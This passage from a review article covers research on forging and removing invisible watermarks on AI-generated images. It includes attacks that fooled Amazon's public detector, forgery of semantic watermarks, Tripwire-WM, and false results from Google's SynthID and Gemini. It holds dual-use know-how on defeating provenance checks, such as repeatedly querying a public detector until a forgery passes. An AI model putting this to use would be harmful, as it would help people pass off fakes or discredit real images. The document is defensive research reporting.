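But Souček and colleagues' own method, which copies the pattern from one image to another, still scored 83% on Video Seal. They attribute this to Video Seal's decoder, which mostly ignores the picture and accepts a pattern made for a different one, even though the embedder fits each pattern to its picture. A content-dependent embedder alone therefore stops averaging attacks but not copying. TrustMark was the hardest to forge, possibly because its embedder and decoder both depend heavily on the picture. Souček and colleagues recommend training decoders to reject watermarks taken from other images.

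Warfare's own results don't fit this explanation. It did better on Video Seal, whose pattern varies, than on MBRS, whose pattern barely varies. Warfare should learn a repeated pattern most easily, so its failure on MBRS probably had more to do with the training than with the watermark. Li and colleagues had used 10,000 marked faces, ten times as many images as this test.

The forgeries in the new test were also much fainter, with a typical change of under three brightness steps per pixel, compared with about 12 for averaging and about 15 for Warfare's original forgeries on faces. Souček and colleagues point out that almost any method can reach almost any bit accuracy if it edits the picture heavily enough. Warfare might have scored higher with larger changes.

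Faintness can't be the whole explanation, though. Souček and colleagues had the MBRS embedder mark a plain gray image, then copied the resulting pattern to photographs. These forgeries scored 80% with even smaller changes, which averaged 52.9 decibels across the schemes. A faint pattern can therefore be enough to forge the watermark, but Warfare hadn't learned the right one.

Souček and colleagues also compared removal methods, but they did not include Warfare, so their test does not confirm its removal results. The comparison shows that a watermark can be both hard to remove and easy to forge. Denoising with a large diffusion model left 86% of CIN's message readable, compared with 56% to 60% for the other three schemes, but CIN was the easiest of the four to forge.

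### Forging Amazon's watermark

*WMCopier* provides the best evidence from a deployed service. The researchers generated 5,000 images with Amazon's Titan image generator and used them to forge Amazon's watermark on 400 pictures from four collections. Amazon's public detector accepted every forgery in three of the collections and 99% in the fourth, nearly always at its highest confidence level. It accepted only 28% to 42% of the forgeries made by image averaging, at a lower confidence level, and that method damaged the pictures more.

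The team reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025 for Titan and a second generator, Nova Canvas. Amazon said the update made detection more robust without reducing its accuracy. *WMCopier* gives no results against the updated system, so it is unclear how much protection the update provides.

This attack differed from Warfare but started from the same position, and the team used the detector only to check the finished forgeries. Its success against a real service under these conditions supports Li and colleagues' general claim more strongly than their own tests on small photographs do.

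*WMCopier* also compares its attack on Stable Signature with image averaging, a simpler method that learns from marked images. Li and colleagues' tests on that scheme included no such comparison. Image averaging scored only 52% to 53%, while WMCopier scored 96% to 98%. Warfare's 99% is also far above the averaging result, although the two teams used different images. Averaging might have done better with more suitable unmarked images, since the WMCopier team used ordinary photographs while the marked images were generated.

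A provider that used fragile watermarks as a sign of forgery would reject many of its own images. *WMCopier* found that forged watermarks usually lost somewhat more bits than genuine ones under compression, blurring or added noise. But genuine images that had already picked up a little noise lost about as many bits as the forgeries, and images that circulate online often suffer this kind of mild damage.

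### Forging from a single image

WMCopier could not forge Tree-Ring, which hides its watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise. Such schemes are often called semantic watermarks. Only 3% to 6% of WMCopier's forgeries passed detection at a threshold that 5% of clean images pass.

That protection did not extend to other attacks. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), Müller and colleagues had already forged semantic watermarks using one marked image and a diffusion model that need not be the provider's own. In *Reject and Report* (2026), Wang, Sun and colleagues ran the attack against two newer schemes, PRC and Gaussian Shading++. When they used the provider's own model, the detectors accepted 92% to 97% of new pictures made with the forged watermark and at least 98% of existing photographs to which it was added. With an older model, the rate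 fell to between 69% and 87% for new pictures but hardly changed for existing photographs.

These two schemes should defeat Warfare because they vary the watermark with every image, so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell marked images from unmarked ones. Warfare's discriminator has to learn that distinction, and without it would give the generator no useful training signal. Müller and colleagues' attack requires no knowledge of what the watermark looks like, because it recovers the starting noise, which contains the watermark, from the marked image and reuses it.

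### Removal and the traces it leaves

Zhao and colleagues proved in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that an attacker can remove an invisible watermark by adding noise to the image and regenerating it, provided the watermark changes the image only slightly. The proof doesn't cover watermarks that shape the whole picture, such as PRC. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), Goonatilake and Ateniese tried a regeneration attack on PRC, and it removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images. Three other methods removed it from every image tested, but they left traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a detector for each of six removal methods, not including Warfare. The detectors caught at least 99% of the processed images and wrongly flagged about 1% of clean ones. In a closer check of five methods, only one of 750 images lost its watermark,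 stayed close to the original and escaped detection. Each detector was trained on examples of the method it was meant to detect, so it might miss an unfamiliar one. Saving the images again as JPEGs cut detection of one method's output to 70%. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that under idealized assumptions an attacker could remove a watermark without leaving any trace.

### Larger pools of messages

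Li and colleagues had tested their defense, which varies the watermark message, with only two messages per user. *WMCopier* tested pools of 10, 50 and 100 messages, with the provider accepting any message in the pool. With 5,000 marked images, the attack succeeded 79% to 97% of the time against 10 messages and 73% to 78% against 100. With 20,000 images, generated at an estimated cost of about $800, it succeeded 93% to 96% of the time against 100 messages.

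A pool of 100 messages may prevent forging rather than just make it harder. Average bit accuracy against that pool stayed between 70% and 73%, even with 50,000 images, and a score that low may be due to chance. If the messages are random and 32 bits long, as in two of the schemes the team tested, the random bits from an unmarked image would match the closest of the 100 messages in about 72% of places.

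The success rate depends just as much on the threshold, which the team aimed to set so that at most 5% of clean images would pass. For a single 32-bit message, that means 22 correct bits. If the team kept this threshold for the whole pool of 100 messages, about 92% of unmarked images would match at least one, and the attack's success would mean very little. Keeping the 5% limit across the pool would require 26 correct bits, or 81%. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the forgeries average 72% of bits correct and nearly all pass.

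The result for 10 messages is more convincing. Forged images scored 76% to 84%, while random bits would match the closest of 10 messages on only about 64% of bits. Small pools therefore don't stop this kind of attack, but the test doesn't show whether large ones do.

### Watermarks that expose a forgery

SemBind, an addition to schemes like PRC, ties the watermark to what the picture shows, so the watermark should fail on any other picture. Wang and colleagues found that it helped but still let many forgeries through. When the attacker had the provider's own model, SemBind accepted 17% to 61% of forged new pictures and 9% to 55% of forgeries on existing photographs. The forgeries it rejected looked like ordinary unmarked images, so the provider would not learn that someone had tried to copy its watermark.

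Wang and colleagues' own scheme, Tripwire-WM, addresses both problems. The provider hides a short coded description of the picture in a part of the starting noise that the watermark doesn't use. A forger who copies the noise also copies the description, so the verifier finds a valid watermark whose description doesn't match the forged picture and reports the image as forged. The watermark also identifies the image the forger copied from, which gives the provider a starting point for an investigation.

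Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries on existing photographs and reported 98% to 100% of them. It did worse on new pictures, accepting fewer than 2% of the forgeries when the prompts were everyday photo captions and 10% to 13% when they came from a collection of prompts written for image generators. Most of the forgeries it missed showed something similar to the original image, so the description still fitted. It accepted at least 99% of genuine images and wrongly reported up to 1% as forged.

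The scheme's designers reported these results, which depend on keeping secret the neural network that writes the descriptions. A forger who understands the design can scramble the hidden description in a way that avoids the report, although the verifier still rejects the image. A provider needs control over the generator's starting noise to use Tripwire-WM, so it can't simply add the scheme to a post hoc watermark such as SynthID.

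### False results from Google's detector

A provider can misattribute an image even without an attack. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

Nothing in Full Fact's findings suggests that anyone had added a watermark to these images, so the case is not evidence of forging. The posters' denials don't prove that the detector was wrong either, because someone could have edited a picture with an AI tool before it reached the politician. But the case shows that a politician who shares a real photograph may have to defend it against a false technical verdict from the company that runs the watermark, with no obvious way to disprove it. People now use SynthID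 on such a scale that even rare errors add up to many false results.

Other errors have come from Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can also run a SynthID check. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked it several times about one image posted by the White House and got contradictory answers. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described a similar problem with a video. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, showed Gemini an entirely AI-generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot, and Gemini replied that the mascot had been added to a real photograph. That answer went beyond what a watermark can show, which is only that an AI tool made or edited an image.

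### What a public detector gives an attacker

The 2023 workshop's condition that attackers have no access to the detector is harder to meet now that Amazon and Google let the public use their detectors. Users can't see the algorithm or the key, but they can check whether the detector finds a watermark in a particular image.

A public detector makes a weak attack more useful because the attacker can check each result. Image averaging fooled Amazon's detector as little as 28% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who couldn't check would publish mostly failed forgeries. With a public detector, the attacker could make ten and keep any that pass. If each had an independent 28% chance, at least one would pass 96% of the time. To remove a watermark, the attacker can similarly keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds it. Daily limits like Google's slow this process, but they do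 little to stop someone who needs only one convincing fake.

Public access also helps people find weaknesses. *WMCopier* tested Amazon's watermark rather than Google's because only Amazon let outsiders check images at the time, and the team's report led to Amazon's update. Defenses that assume a private detector may need new tests before a company offers them to the public. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume that a forger cannot query the Tripwire-WM verifier.
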